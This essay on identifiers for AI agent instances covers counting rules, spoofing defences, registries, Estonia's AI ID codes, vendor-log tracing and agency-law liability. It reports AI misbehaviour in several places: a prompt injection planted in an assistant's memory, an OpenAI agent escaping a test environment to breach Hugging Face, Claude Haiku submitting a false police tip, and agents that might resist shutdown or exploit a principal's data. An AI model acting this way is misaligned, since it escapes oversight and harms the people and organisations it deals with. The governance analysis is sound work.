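# Identifiers for AI agents and their instances, from tracing actions to legal entities

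## What counts as one instance of an AI agent

An identifier for an AI agent is a unique string that refers to one running use of an AI system, together with information about that use. Governance researchers began to propose such identifiers in 2023 and 2024, as AI companies moved from systems that only produce text or images to systems that act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the term "AI agent" for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early commercial example. It operated a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries or book a flight.

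Suppose an AI agent books and cancels the same hotel room forty times in an afternoon, and the hotel loses a weekend's trade. The hotel knows at most the name of the product, which millions of people use. From the name alone, the hotel cannot tell who sent the agent, whether somebody hijacked it, or whether the agent now asking for a room in June is the same one. Before anyone can be held responsible for the damage, someone has to identify which agent did it, and it is not obvious what counts as one agent when the software can run in a million copies at once.

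*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses a scheduling assistant to distinguish the parties, and the same example can illustrate the other terms. The model is GPT-4's parameters, which OpenAI trained. An application developer writes standing instructions for the model, supplies a template for invitations and builds a user interface. The system is the model together with the software that runs it and offers it to users. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for users, a role that OpenAI and the application developer share here. A customer then opens a session, which is an instance, and tells the assistant which meetings to arrange. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, which is the customer, or the customer's employer if the meetings are the employer's business. Many instances can run on one model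 at the same time, so the same parameters may produce a rude invitation in one session and a polite one in another.

Most of the discussion is in three texts. The first is *Governing AI Agents* by Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who posted it in April 2024 and revised it in February 2025; the text for the Notre Dame Law Review is Kolt (2026). It uses the economics of delegation and the common law of agency (the rules for one party acting on behalf of another) to describe what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents, and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on them. It calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, and expressly leaves legal personhood aside. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author is Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes one piece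 of such infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nine kinds, including IDs. Earlier, Shavit and colleagues had suggested a unique identifier for each agent instance, modelled on business registrations, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had discussed identifiers alongside monitoring and activity logs.

### Why the instance is the unit

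In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues argue for giving IDs to instances because an ID for a whole system could usefully contain only information that holds for every user, whatever that user had typed. It could include test results for GPT-4, but not the fact that one session picked up a malicious instruction this morning, which a hotel or a bank would want to know. Two instances of one system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, because an attacker hijacked one of them (for example, by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads), or because one malfunctioned. They may also have access to different tools.

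This rests on Chan and colleagues' view that two instances are causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as one user's bank account. Instance A's past malfunctions therefore matter to anyone dealing with A but, by default, not to someone dealing with instance B. An investigator with instance-level records can also collect all the sessions of one user or one system, whereas nobody can split a system-wide record back into sessions.

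Causally independent instances can still behave alike, however. Two instances of a system run on the same parameters, so if one obeys commands hidden in a web page, the other probably would too, even if the two have never interacted. Chan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the behaviour of other instances can help predict what a given instance will do, and they leave open how much of that information its ID should include. Their argument is strongest for recording what has already happened. For predicting how an agent will behave next, the system's test results may well be more useful than the agent's own short history.

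The identifiers already in use do not identify individual instances. A user account separates one customer of the scheduling assistant from the next, but a customer with six open sessions still has one account. API tokens, the strings a program uses to show that it has permission to use an online service, usually identify a user or a device, and they work for only one service at a time. Chan and colleagues note in the infrastructure paper that an OAuth token (a common form of login credential) cannot link what an agent did on a hotel's site to what it did on an airline's, cannot link sub-agents to the agent that created them, and does not apply to dealings between two agents. IP addresses change, and several people may share one. A system card, the document that sets out a system's properties and test results, describes every instance equally, so it cannot distinguish one from another. A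 program could put the system's name in its requests, but any other program could copy the name. The EU AI Act requires that people learn when they are dealing with an AI system, but knowing this does not tell them which one it is.

### Two definitions

In the body of the ID paper, an instance corresponds to a context window and a user. The context window is the text that a language model takes into account when it produces its next output, so one instance of a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Chan and colleagues warn in a footnote that this definition leaves out memory and is based on the language models of the time. Their appendix gives a more general version, in which an instance corresponds to an initial user and an interaction history. It begins when the system is first ready to take that user's inputs, and the user may be a single human, a group of humans or another piece of software.

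The 2025 definition is broader. An agent instance is now the underlying model plus its basic components, running for a particular user, and it corresponds to an interaction history, a set of available tools and memory. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the process IDs of an operating system. A computer gives every running program a number, so two running copies of the same text editor have different numbers, and the user can shut down one that has frozen without losing work in the other. The comparison fits well if the aim is to stop or slow down one agent among many. It fits the hotel's problem less well, because the hotel needs a reference that other organisations can still interpret weeks later, and a process number identifies a program only on one machine and only while the program runs (the operating system will later reuse it).

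### The counting rules

Users and deployers can easily copy an interaction history, resume it or combine it with another, so a definition of an instance based on histories needs rules for these cases. "IDs for AI Systems" (Chan et al.) proposes such rules, some only tentatively. It assumes an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, so an event can change either part.

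| Event | How to count it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | New instance | A new history begins |
| Reloaded chat | Same instance | Earlier incidents and context still bear on its behaviour |
| Regenerated answer (branch) | Separate instances | Each line of conversation can go on without affecting the other |
| Several instances combined (merge) | One new instance alongside the old ones | The originals can keep running |
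| Fine-tuned system | New system | Further training can change behaviour |
| Different underlying model | New system | ChatGPT on GPT-4 is not the same system as ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 |

Chan and colleagues would also accept a new ID for the reloaded chat, linked to the old one. They want anyone who encounters the resumed conversation to be able to find out about its past.

A branch arises when two instances share a past and then continue separately. Suppose the customer dislikes the assistant's draft of an invitation, presses "regenerate", and carries on both conversations, one from each draft. From that point, what is said in one need not affect the other. Copying an existing instance's inputs to start one for a different user also creates a branch. The paper is less clear about how many instances exist after the customer presses the button once. Under its definitions, regenerating a response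 creates a new instance, which makes two in all. In its later discussion of how to assign IDs, each branch has its own ID and both are linked to an ancestor, which on a natural reading makes three.

Chan and colleagues partly answer this by observing that once IDs link back to ancestors, different ways of drawing the boundary give an interested party the same information. That seems right about information, but the boundary still matters if the hotel blocks agents by ID. Pressing "regenerate" once would then produce an agent that isn't blocked, unless the hotel's software also follows the links.

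A merge creates a new instance from two or more existing ones. The paper's example is a program that takes two users' instances, has them debate based on both users' inputs, and returns a result to both users. The composite gets its own ID because each user can keep using their original instance in the meantime. A deployer can detect the composite only if it also runs the program that combines the instances. If a user's own software queries two instances and blends their answers, the deployer sees two ordinary sessions.

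The rules for fine-tuning and for a change of model concern the system half of the identifier and do not settle what happens to the instance half when a conversation is already under way. Suppose the deployer replaces the model overnight and the customer resumes yesterday's chat in the morning. The system half of the ID should change. The history is continuous, so by the rule for reloaded chats this is the same instance, yet the new model produced none of the earlier messages. Keeping the instance half would help an investigator trace what the agent did yesterday, but it might mislead anyone who relied on the agent's earlier good conduct to predict how it will behave now.

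### Shared memory and short-lived sub-agents

Chat sessions are easy to count as separate instances, but shared memory complicates the count. Suppose the scheduling assistant has a file of notes that every new session reads and adds to. In March, the customer receives an email with a hidden instruction to copy all invitations to an outside address, and the assistant saves the instruction in the file as one of the customer's preferences. In May, the customer opens a new session, which reads the note and follows it. Under the new-chat rule, the May session is a new instance, and nothing in it before it reads the notes explains what it does. But the two sessions are not causally independent, because they share the file, much as two instances might share a bank account.

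The 2024 paper acknowledges that its short definition leaves out memory. The 2025 definition includes memory but can be read in two ways. If the memory defines the instance, then the March and May sessions belong to one long-lived instance, and so do any two sessions the customer has open at once, even when one is arranging a funeral and the other a sales call. If each session is a separate instance, the sessions share the notes, and each ID should point to them. The second reading seems better because it keeps the rule for branches intact, and the ID paper already lists external memory among the things an ID might include. It does create more work for investigators, as Chan and colleagues foresaw in the visibility paper. A user can start another agent with an old one's memory, so an investigator may have to combine the logs of several agents where one continues another.

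An agent that runs for months with an unbroken history is one instance on either definition. But if an attacker hijacks it in the fifth week, its conduct before the attack is a poor guide to its conduct afterwards. Chan and colleagues mention in a footnote that it may become desirable to have finer identifiers that cover an instance between two points in time.

Sub-agents multiply the count. AutoGPT, an early agent on top of GPT-4, could already spawn sub-agents to help with its tasks, as Kolt notes, and an agent may also call copies of itself or train another one. Suppose the scheduling assistant creates two hundred sub-agents, one for each guest at a conference, and each exists for a few seconds. The definition copes with this without strain. Since the initial user can be a piece of software, every sub-agent is an instance whose initial user is the assistant, and the total is 201. (If the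 assistant hands its whole history to each of them, they are branches.)

The figure of 201 is of little use to a person whom one of the instances contacts. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and the instance creates many descendants that each work on one individual. A target who blocks the descendant that sent the message has probably blocked something that has already stopped running. To trace the message to a person, the target needs a link from the descendant to the instance that created it, and from that instance to the person. Counting 201 also requires records that may not exist, because, as Chan and colleagues wrote in January 2024, there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

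Two strangers' sessions that share no memory are not perfectly separate either. Chan and colleagues say that their abstraction could be "leaky" because, if one processor handles both sessions, programming errors or shortcuts such as approximate matrix multiplication might let one session's computation interfere with the other's. In 2025 they add that instances need not be separated in hardware, since a deployer can process requests from different instances in one batch. They raise interference as a possibility, and it seems minor compared with a shared notes file. It would matter in the rare case where an agent did something that nothing in its own history or memory could explain, because the cause might then lie in a stranger's session, and there would be no reason for any ID to link to that session.

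## How an agent ID would link an action to an instance and a person

The hotel whose room an agent booked and cancelled forty times has to trace the bookings to one instance, and then trace that instance to somebody who can answer for it. In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues describe an agent ID that would help with both steps. It is a container that holds an identifier and a set of attributes.

The identifier is the two-part string for the system and instance, written *system_identifier:instance_identifier*. Attributes are any other information that might matter to somebody dealing with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, the deployer's standing instructions or the other instances it has created. An attribute can be as narrow as the incidents in a single session or as broad as every incident involving hospitals and one version of GPT-4. An ID can contain an attribute or link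 to it, much as an aircraft's tail number links to maintenance records for the aircraft and its parts.

For a first trial, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. Only the links need instance-level identifiers, because the card and the database would be the same for every session. Chan and colleagues present the links partly as a simple way to test whether identifying instances is useful.

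The assistant would send its ID to the hotel's software when it requests a room. Auditors and regulators might obtain the ID later, from the hotel or from stored records. The deployer could show each party different information, for example by revealing the customer's name only to the authorities. The system prompt is a harder case, because it may contain the customer's private details as well as a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). The hotel has good reason to know about a jailbreak, so the deployer could disclose whether there is one and withhold the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to stop anyone who receives a user's identity from passing it on.

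### When a counterparty can believe an ID

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the hotel can rely on an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, it must really have been made by the author it names, it must belong to the agent making the booking, and the hotel must trust the author. Attackers can break the first three conditions, and for each kind of attack Chan and colleagues cite an existing technology to illustrate a defence.

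Tampering means altering the ID on its way to the hotel. TLS, the encryption that web browsers already use, would prevent this for digital assistants. Spoofing means writing a false ID and claiming that a reputable deployer issued it. Digital signatures defend against spoofing: the deployer signs the ID with a private key, the hotel checks the signature with the matching public key, and a trusted third party vouches that the public key is the deployer's.

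Instance spoofing is harder to stop. The attacker copies a genuine ID from a well-behaved agent and attaches it to their own agent. The signature is still valid because the deployer did sign that ID. The deployer therefore has to tie the ID to each output, and Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from. A C2PA claim is valid only for the content it was made for, so an attacker could not move it to a different message.

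If these defences fail, IDs could do more harm than having no IDs at all. An attacker's agent could send spam under a stranger's ID, and the stranger might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore say that investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive or sole evidence, and that everyone who can see an ID should be able to find out if it has been compromised.

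An ID can pass every check and still contain false information. The deployer may have linked to the wrong document or an outdated one. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so a verifiable ID could have led the hotel to test results for a different version. Chan and colleagues propose regular audits, but auditors can fail too. In the infrastructure paper, they cite the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others. A correct ID also doesn't show that the customer wanted what the agent did, because a hijacked assistant still presents its own genuine ID.

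### Following a scam call back to its user

In one of the ID paper's cases, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several deployers. Each sub-agent gives a telephone company its ID, which identifies its deployer and links to the original agent. The company includes this ID in the call detail record for every call. When victims complain, the company alerts the police, who look up the records and contact the deployers, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs. The police then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and so to its user.

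The links between deployers look like the weakest part of this chain. A sub-agent's deployer can record an ancestor only if it learns the first agent's ID when the sub-agent starts, and a scammer has good reason to withhold that ID. A user can also break the chain by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, which creates an instance with the same history but no link to the old one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could look for similarities between the inputs of a user's sessions, though they say such invasive measures may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains. This would also miss a conversation that the user had pasted into another company's chat.

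A scammer could avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that does not issue them, or by running a model without a deployer. The telephone company could respond by refusing a line to any agent without an ID. That would also shut out people who run harmless agents on their own computers, so Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates behind secure websites. They leave the details to future work. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that a website's operator controls its domain name, not that the operator is honest. If people running their own agents could get IDs just as automatically, a scammer could present a valid ID that they had written themselves.

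Even if every link holds, the police might not have needed the IDs. They could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company had recorded them. Chan and colleagues concede that, on a conservative view, IDs would save time in this case but not enable an otherwise impossible investigation. Saving time could still matter a lot if there are many such cases. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, but that each incident requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

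### Tying an agent to a person without publishing a name

An ancestor link connects one instance to another, but the last instance must still be connected to a person. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues assign this step to identity binding, which authenticates a legal person and then links that person to an agent or its actions. Certification supplies verified claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it. The agent ID would provide the certificates and bound identities to anyone dealing with the agent. In the hotel example, binding would link the assistant to a particular customer, a certificate might state that the assistant needs approval before spending money, and the ID would show which session made the booking.

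Binding does not require anyone to publish the customer's name. Chan and colleagues compare it to car registration, where anyone can read a number plate but must go through a registry to find the driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and, if a dispute arose, release it or use it on the hotel's behalf. Or the hotel might learn only that a real person is responsible. A binding can also cover people other than the user, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer that has agreed to bear some of the risk.

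Somebody must still collect the names, and whoever stores them could lose them in a breach or be forced to hand them to a government. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even the threat of losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers and endanger people whom others want to expose. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents, and that it needs proportionate confidentiality rules where it is used.

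Even without the user's name, an ID could work like a tracking cookie. If the assistant uses one ID for months, the services it visits can use that ID to build a record of what its user likes. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the assistant, and attackers who obtained the records could pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit. This is hard to avoid, because a lasting ID that lets the hotel recognise a troublesome agent in June also lets it keep a history of a well-behaved one.

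People could also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, since a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. Their answer is weaker when someone uses a properly identified agent to buy something and then gives it to someone else, which they compare to buying alcohol for a minor.

### Who would ask for IDs

A scammer gains nothing by presenting an ID, and an honest user may gain little, so most of the pressure to use IDs would have to come from the parties that agents deal with. Governments could require banks to obtain an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Online services could let identified agents skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots out, and could limit how many requests other agents may send. Platforms have their own reasons to want identity binding. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating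 music and streaming it through fake accounts. They also cite HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, which became normal without central enforcement once browsers and search engines began to favour it.

Asking agents for IDs would be harder for a hotel's website than for a service that only agents use, because humans and ordinary programs, which have no agent IDs, also visit the site. The site would have to recognise an agent before it could ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHA-like tests as a stopgap, although they note that software has become better at passing them.

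If IDs became common, few others might be willing to deal with agents that lacked them. Chan and colleagues worry that users would then have to accept the loss of privacy to avoid being shut out. Services might also rank users by the information in their agents' IDs, and could unfairly refuse some groups because of a misleading correlation with fraud.

For these reasons Chan and colleagues call for limited experiments rather than a universal requirement. They would begin where agents can do the most damage, such as in financial transactions and in contacting humans, and they would slow down agents without IDs rather than block them. This is hard to reconcile with their remedy in the scam-call case, which was to refuse unidentified agents a phone line. A rate limit would reduce scam calls, but the police would have no ID to help them trace the calls that got through.

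### Registries, national codes and vendors' logs

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Chocron and colleagues recount, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the company to contact, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

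Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite this breach in their account of a workshop in August, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators designed an ID system. An agent would register with a third-party registry, name its principal and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The hotel would see the identifier but not the principal's name, and could ask the registry to trace the agent if something went wrong. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its underlying model, test results, principal and scope of authority. The hotel might ignore the identifier for a cheap booking or only check that it exists, while a bank facing a large transfer could ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues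 think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new law.

In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same account, so two services cannot match their records. If the workshop's identifiers work the same way, they would largely solve the cookie problem. But they would also provide less of what Chan and colleagues wanted from IDs, because the hotel and an airline would have to go through the registry to discover that the same agent had caused trouble for both.

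Hadfield and colleagues also want a protocol to track the genealogy of agents as people fork, clone and merge them, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They describe no mechanism for this. A registry that depends on agents to register would, like a deployer, have trouble finding out about copies that somebody made by hand.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry with different priorities. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official endorsement. Each agent would receive a permanent identifier that nobody could reassign or revoke. At the highest levels of assurance, each identity would also need its own physical security device, which would make it expensive to create thousands of fake ones. But the design accommodates human operators without requiring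 them, so a scam victim could establish that the same agent had called twice and still not find a person to sue.

Estonia has started with the link to a person. In June 2026 the Estonian Government, in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), announced plans for "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits. For example, an owner could allow an agent to view data but not change it, or to make payments only up to a certain sum. In a personal essay, *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, disputed some headlines that presented this as legal rights for bots. Estonians already delegate tasks digitally. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, and the tax office's system records what the company has allowed her to do.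 The code would work similarly for software. It would be a second identity for the owner, who could use it for many agents.

On that description, the code would perform identity binding but would not identify the instance. A tax office could tell that the customer's software had filed a return, but it would need other records to find out which of six sessions did it. The plan has since become narrower. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reported in October that at first only individuals would be able to register, with one agent each, and that experts feared the scheme would create security risks and miss its goals. The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a code, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

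Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no registration. Many agents, including those of criminals, run on models hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs each request against an account. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it and notes the time. The vendor then searches its logs for that short period to find the session that received the signal. An unusual reference code is enough if the operator is not trying to hide. If the operator filters or rewrites what the agent reads, the investigator instead uses a combination of ordinary features, such as the topic and tone of a conversation, that the agent needs to do its job.

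In tests on conversations, web pages and simulated hacking tasks, the method recovered 96 to 97 per cent of marked sessions when nobody interfered. It also wrongly matched between 1.5 and 10.6 per cent of unmarked ones, depending on the setting. A vendor may be running many sessions at once, and even at 1.5 per cent, a search of 10,000 unmarked conversations would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting cut false matches in conversations to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 in 10,000, and still found 79 per cent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues treat the results as a list of candidates for the vendor to review before anyone acts on them.

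When operators knew which features might serve as signals and rewrote them, recovery barely fell for web pages but dropped from 96 to 19 per cent for conversations. In related tests, however, such rewriting also damaged content that the agents needed. The method does not cover agents that run entirely on their operators' own machines, because no vendor has logs of them. The investigator must also reach the agent while it is still active. If the hotel's forty bookings came from an agent that has finished and will not return, the investigator can no longer plant a signal, whereas an ID stored with each booking would still be there.

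## Who should be liable once an agent has been identified

Even with a correct ID, the hotel may not know whom to sue. Suppose it learns that one session of the scheduling assistant made all forty bookings, and a registry releases the customer's name. The customer says they asked for one room. The application developer blames the model, and the company that trained the model blames hidden instructions on a web page the assistant read.

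Kolt analyzes this problem using the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when the two parties' aims or knowledge differ, and agency law, which also determines when a person is liable for what someone else did on their behalf. He does not claim that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense, and he reports an apparent consensus that it cannot be one.

The main authority for that consensus is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law. Comment e to section 1.04, as Kolt quotes it, rules out a program as either principal or agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view the assistant is a tool, like the customer's telephone. Kolt observes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article in support and none of the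 earlier scholarship against it. Some scholars think the case for applying agency law grows as agents become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law instead stops being useful as autonomy grows, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues for adapting the existing tools of agency law to AI agents rather than abandoning them.

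### What goes wrong when people delegate to software

Three of the problems Kolt describes also arise with human agents. One is information asymmetry. A customer can't easily tell in advance whether a general assistant is fit for a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. A human agent must pass on material facts that they know or should know, but nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".

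Authority is a problem because instructions are never complete. Kolt uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The agent has to decide which platform to use, what to sell and how far it may go in marketing. Loyalty, the duty to act for the principal's benefit, is a problem even if the agent has no interests of its own (Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that some do). Private companies build these agents for profit, and an agent could use a customer's confidential information to produce personalised marketing.

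Delegation to sub-agents further complicates following a chain of IDs. Under the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do some of the agent's work for the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Agents generally may not appoint subagents, but Kolt gives two exceptions. An agent may do so if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

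These exceptions fit poorly when the assistant creates two hundred sub-agents to invite guests to a conference. The customer never mentioned sub-agents, so any consent would have to come from a setting or the terms of service. The rule also depends on what the assistant reasonably believed, and Kolt calls determining what an AI agent believes challenging and controversial. The emergency exception could cover almost every case, because someone can nearly always argue that software acting in milliseconds had no time to ask.

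Kolt also raises questions that agency law was not built to answer. Should a sub-agent report only to the agent that created it, or also to the human? If their interests conflict, whose side should it take, given that the human probably knows far less about the sub-agent than the agent does? May an AI agent appoint humans? This is now a practical question, because researchers testing GPT-4 used it to recruit a crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Roles can also shift during a transaction, so that a sub-agent comes to act for several principals at once. Kolt thinks agency law offers guidance here but is unlikely to offer a full solution.

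Read together, the subagent rule and comment e leave a further gap. In a human chain, every link is a person who can be sued. If the appointing agent is a program, the rule assigns responsibility to something that has no legal capacity to bear it, so someone else must bear it, perhaps the customer, the assistant's deployer or the sub-agent's deployer. Treating all two hundred sub-agents as the customer's instruments gives a quick answer, but it is less convincing when a second company runs them under its own standing instructions, because that company is using them too. An ancestor link would show that a sub-agent came from the assistant, but not that the customer had authorised the assistant to create it.

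### Why a penalty may have no effect on an agent

People who hire human agents reward good work, monitor the agents and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts that any of these methods carries over easily to AI agents. Bonuses and profit shares work on people who want money, whereas robots, as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it, "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". AI agents also often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, offering a bonus would not stop a customer-service agent from misstating a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

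Monitoring is expensive when agents act at great speed and scale, and some of their actions may be too unintuitive for a human to assess. A person who checked everything would also lose much of the benefit of delegating. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses, and a failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on them. Monitoring also only detects misconduct, so someone still has to respond to it.

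When an agent misbehaves, its principal can end the relationship, the law can impose penalties, and other people can refuse to deal with it. Switching off an AI agent may be costly for a business that depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. A fine or a prison sentence deters only someone who values money or liberty. Developers could try to build agents that value both, but Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with its principal, which is the problem agency law tries to solve, and that an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

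These arguments against punishing the software are much weaker as arguments against punishing the people behind it, as two of Kolt's own footnotes suggest. In one, Kolt notes that corporations, which also can't be imprisoned, raise a similar difficulty. The other cites an argument that AI producers may care a good deal about their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. Kolt's proposals put liability on the developers, deployers and users.

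Kolt's scheme includes IDs one step earlier, under what he calls visibility. He describes them briefly, as a way to indicate that an AI agent was involved in an activity. In a footnote he adds that visibility is especially important for establishing causation, which a claimant generally has to prove. The hotel would have to show which agent made the bookings and why. An ID largely settles which agent it was, but it can do little more to establish why than direct an investigator to the right log. It is easier to investigate why an AI agent acted than why a human did, because developers can design agents to record everything they do and can read their intermediate reasoning. Kolt cautions that this reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

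### Choosing among many hands

Once a cause is established, Kolt asks who should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care. Deciding who should be liable is difficult because of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Different companies may build an agent's components, assemble them, and offer the agent to users, who then put it to work. Each contributes to the harm, but none may seem responsible for all of it. Some researchers suspect that companies may even arrange their supply chains this way on purpose.

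If liability fell on whoever was most at fault, everyone involved could point to the agent's autonomy. Agency law could make matters worse if courts applied it naively. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver argues in a passage that Kolt quotes. A customer who lets the assistant book anything without asking would then be less likely to be held liable than one who approves each booking.

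Kolt proposes instead looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Evidence that a party could have prevented the harm includes its access to information about the agent, such as safety test results, and its power to change the agent's design or operation. In the hotel case, this would usually favour suing the developer or deployer rather than the customer. For example, if hidden text on a web page hijacked the assistant, the customer would probably have had no way to train it to ignore such text.

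This test is hard to apply when one party could have prevented the harm and another has the money to repair it, for example when a start-up with no money built the assistant and a rich company used it. Kolt offers no rule for weighing ability to prevent harm against ability to pay, though he cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. The test could also recreate a version of the problem it is meant to solve. If a court looked only at the information a deployer had, a deployer that ran no safety tests would fare better than a careful one. The court would have to ask what the deployer could reasonably have found out.

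### When liability arises, and how much care is enough

Kolt finds the Restatement more helpful on when a principal is liable. Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if it falls within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratifies it. Section 7.05 adds liability for the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Under a similar rule for AI, the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents could be liable even if nobody authorised the harmful act. The rule would also remove much of the incentive to give up control, because failure to supervise would itself be a ground of liability.

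But negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A developer could say that nobody had seen an agent fail in quite this way before. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous agents, argues that this defence misallocates responsibility when it rests on how novel or complex the particular causal pathway was. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes it. It is easy to foresee that an assistant with access to a payment card might make unwanted bookings, even though hardly anyone would foresee it booking one room forty times because of a sentence hidden in a recipe blog.

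Kolt bases the standard of care on section 8.08, which requires an agent to show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills. Applied to AI, this suggests a higher standard for an agent built for medicine or tax than for a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt thinks this reasonable at first glance but worries that it might lead rich developers such as OpenAI and Google to leave specialised agents to smaller companies, whose products would be less reliable and less safe.

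That worry depends on general-purpose agents being held to an easier standard than specialized ones for the same task. If the standard depended on the task, a developer would gain nothing by calling its tax agent a general assistant. Legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a possible minimum, which is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

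On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form there, saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was never forwarded to the police. They learned of it only on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, lists the wrongful submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

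It is unusually easy to say who should be liable here. Anthropic found the incident while reviewing its own evaluations and internal use, so it appears to have been developer, deployer and principal at once. It could have kept the model off live forms, and it has the money to repair any damage. Fortune reports that Anthropic was already changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

It is less clear whether the circumstances would justify liability. Anthropic calls the actions unintended, and there is no sign that it ratified the tip. But filling in a form is an obvious way to follow an instruction to perform an example task on a page that contains one. A court applying section 7.04 by analogy would need the exact instructions to decide whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Under section 7.05, it could ask whether Anthropic was negligent to let a model choose its own tasks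 on random live websites. A false murder tip was perhaps hard to foresee, but it was easy to foresee that the model might submit a form on a stranger's website. The court could also ask why the police heard nothing for almost twelve weeks.

The standard of care would probably not be in dispute. A human employee who invented a murder tip to practise using websites would fall below any plausible standard, and on Ayres and Balkin's principle Anthropic should not be held to a lower standard because it used software. The claim would more likely fail for lack of damage, since the tip went no further than the spam records. If detectives had spent a week on it, the police would have had a cost to recover.

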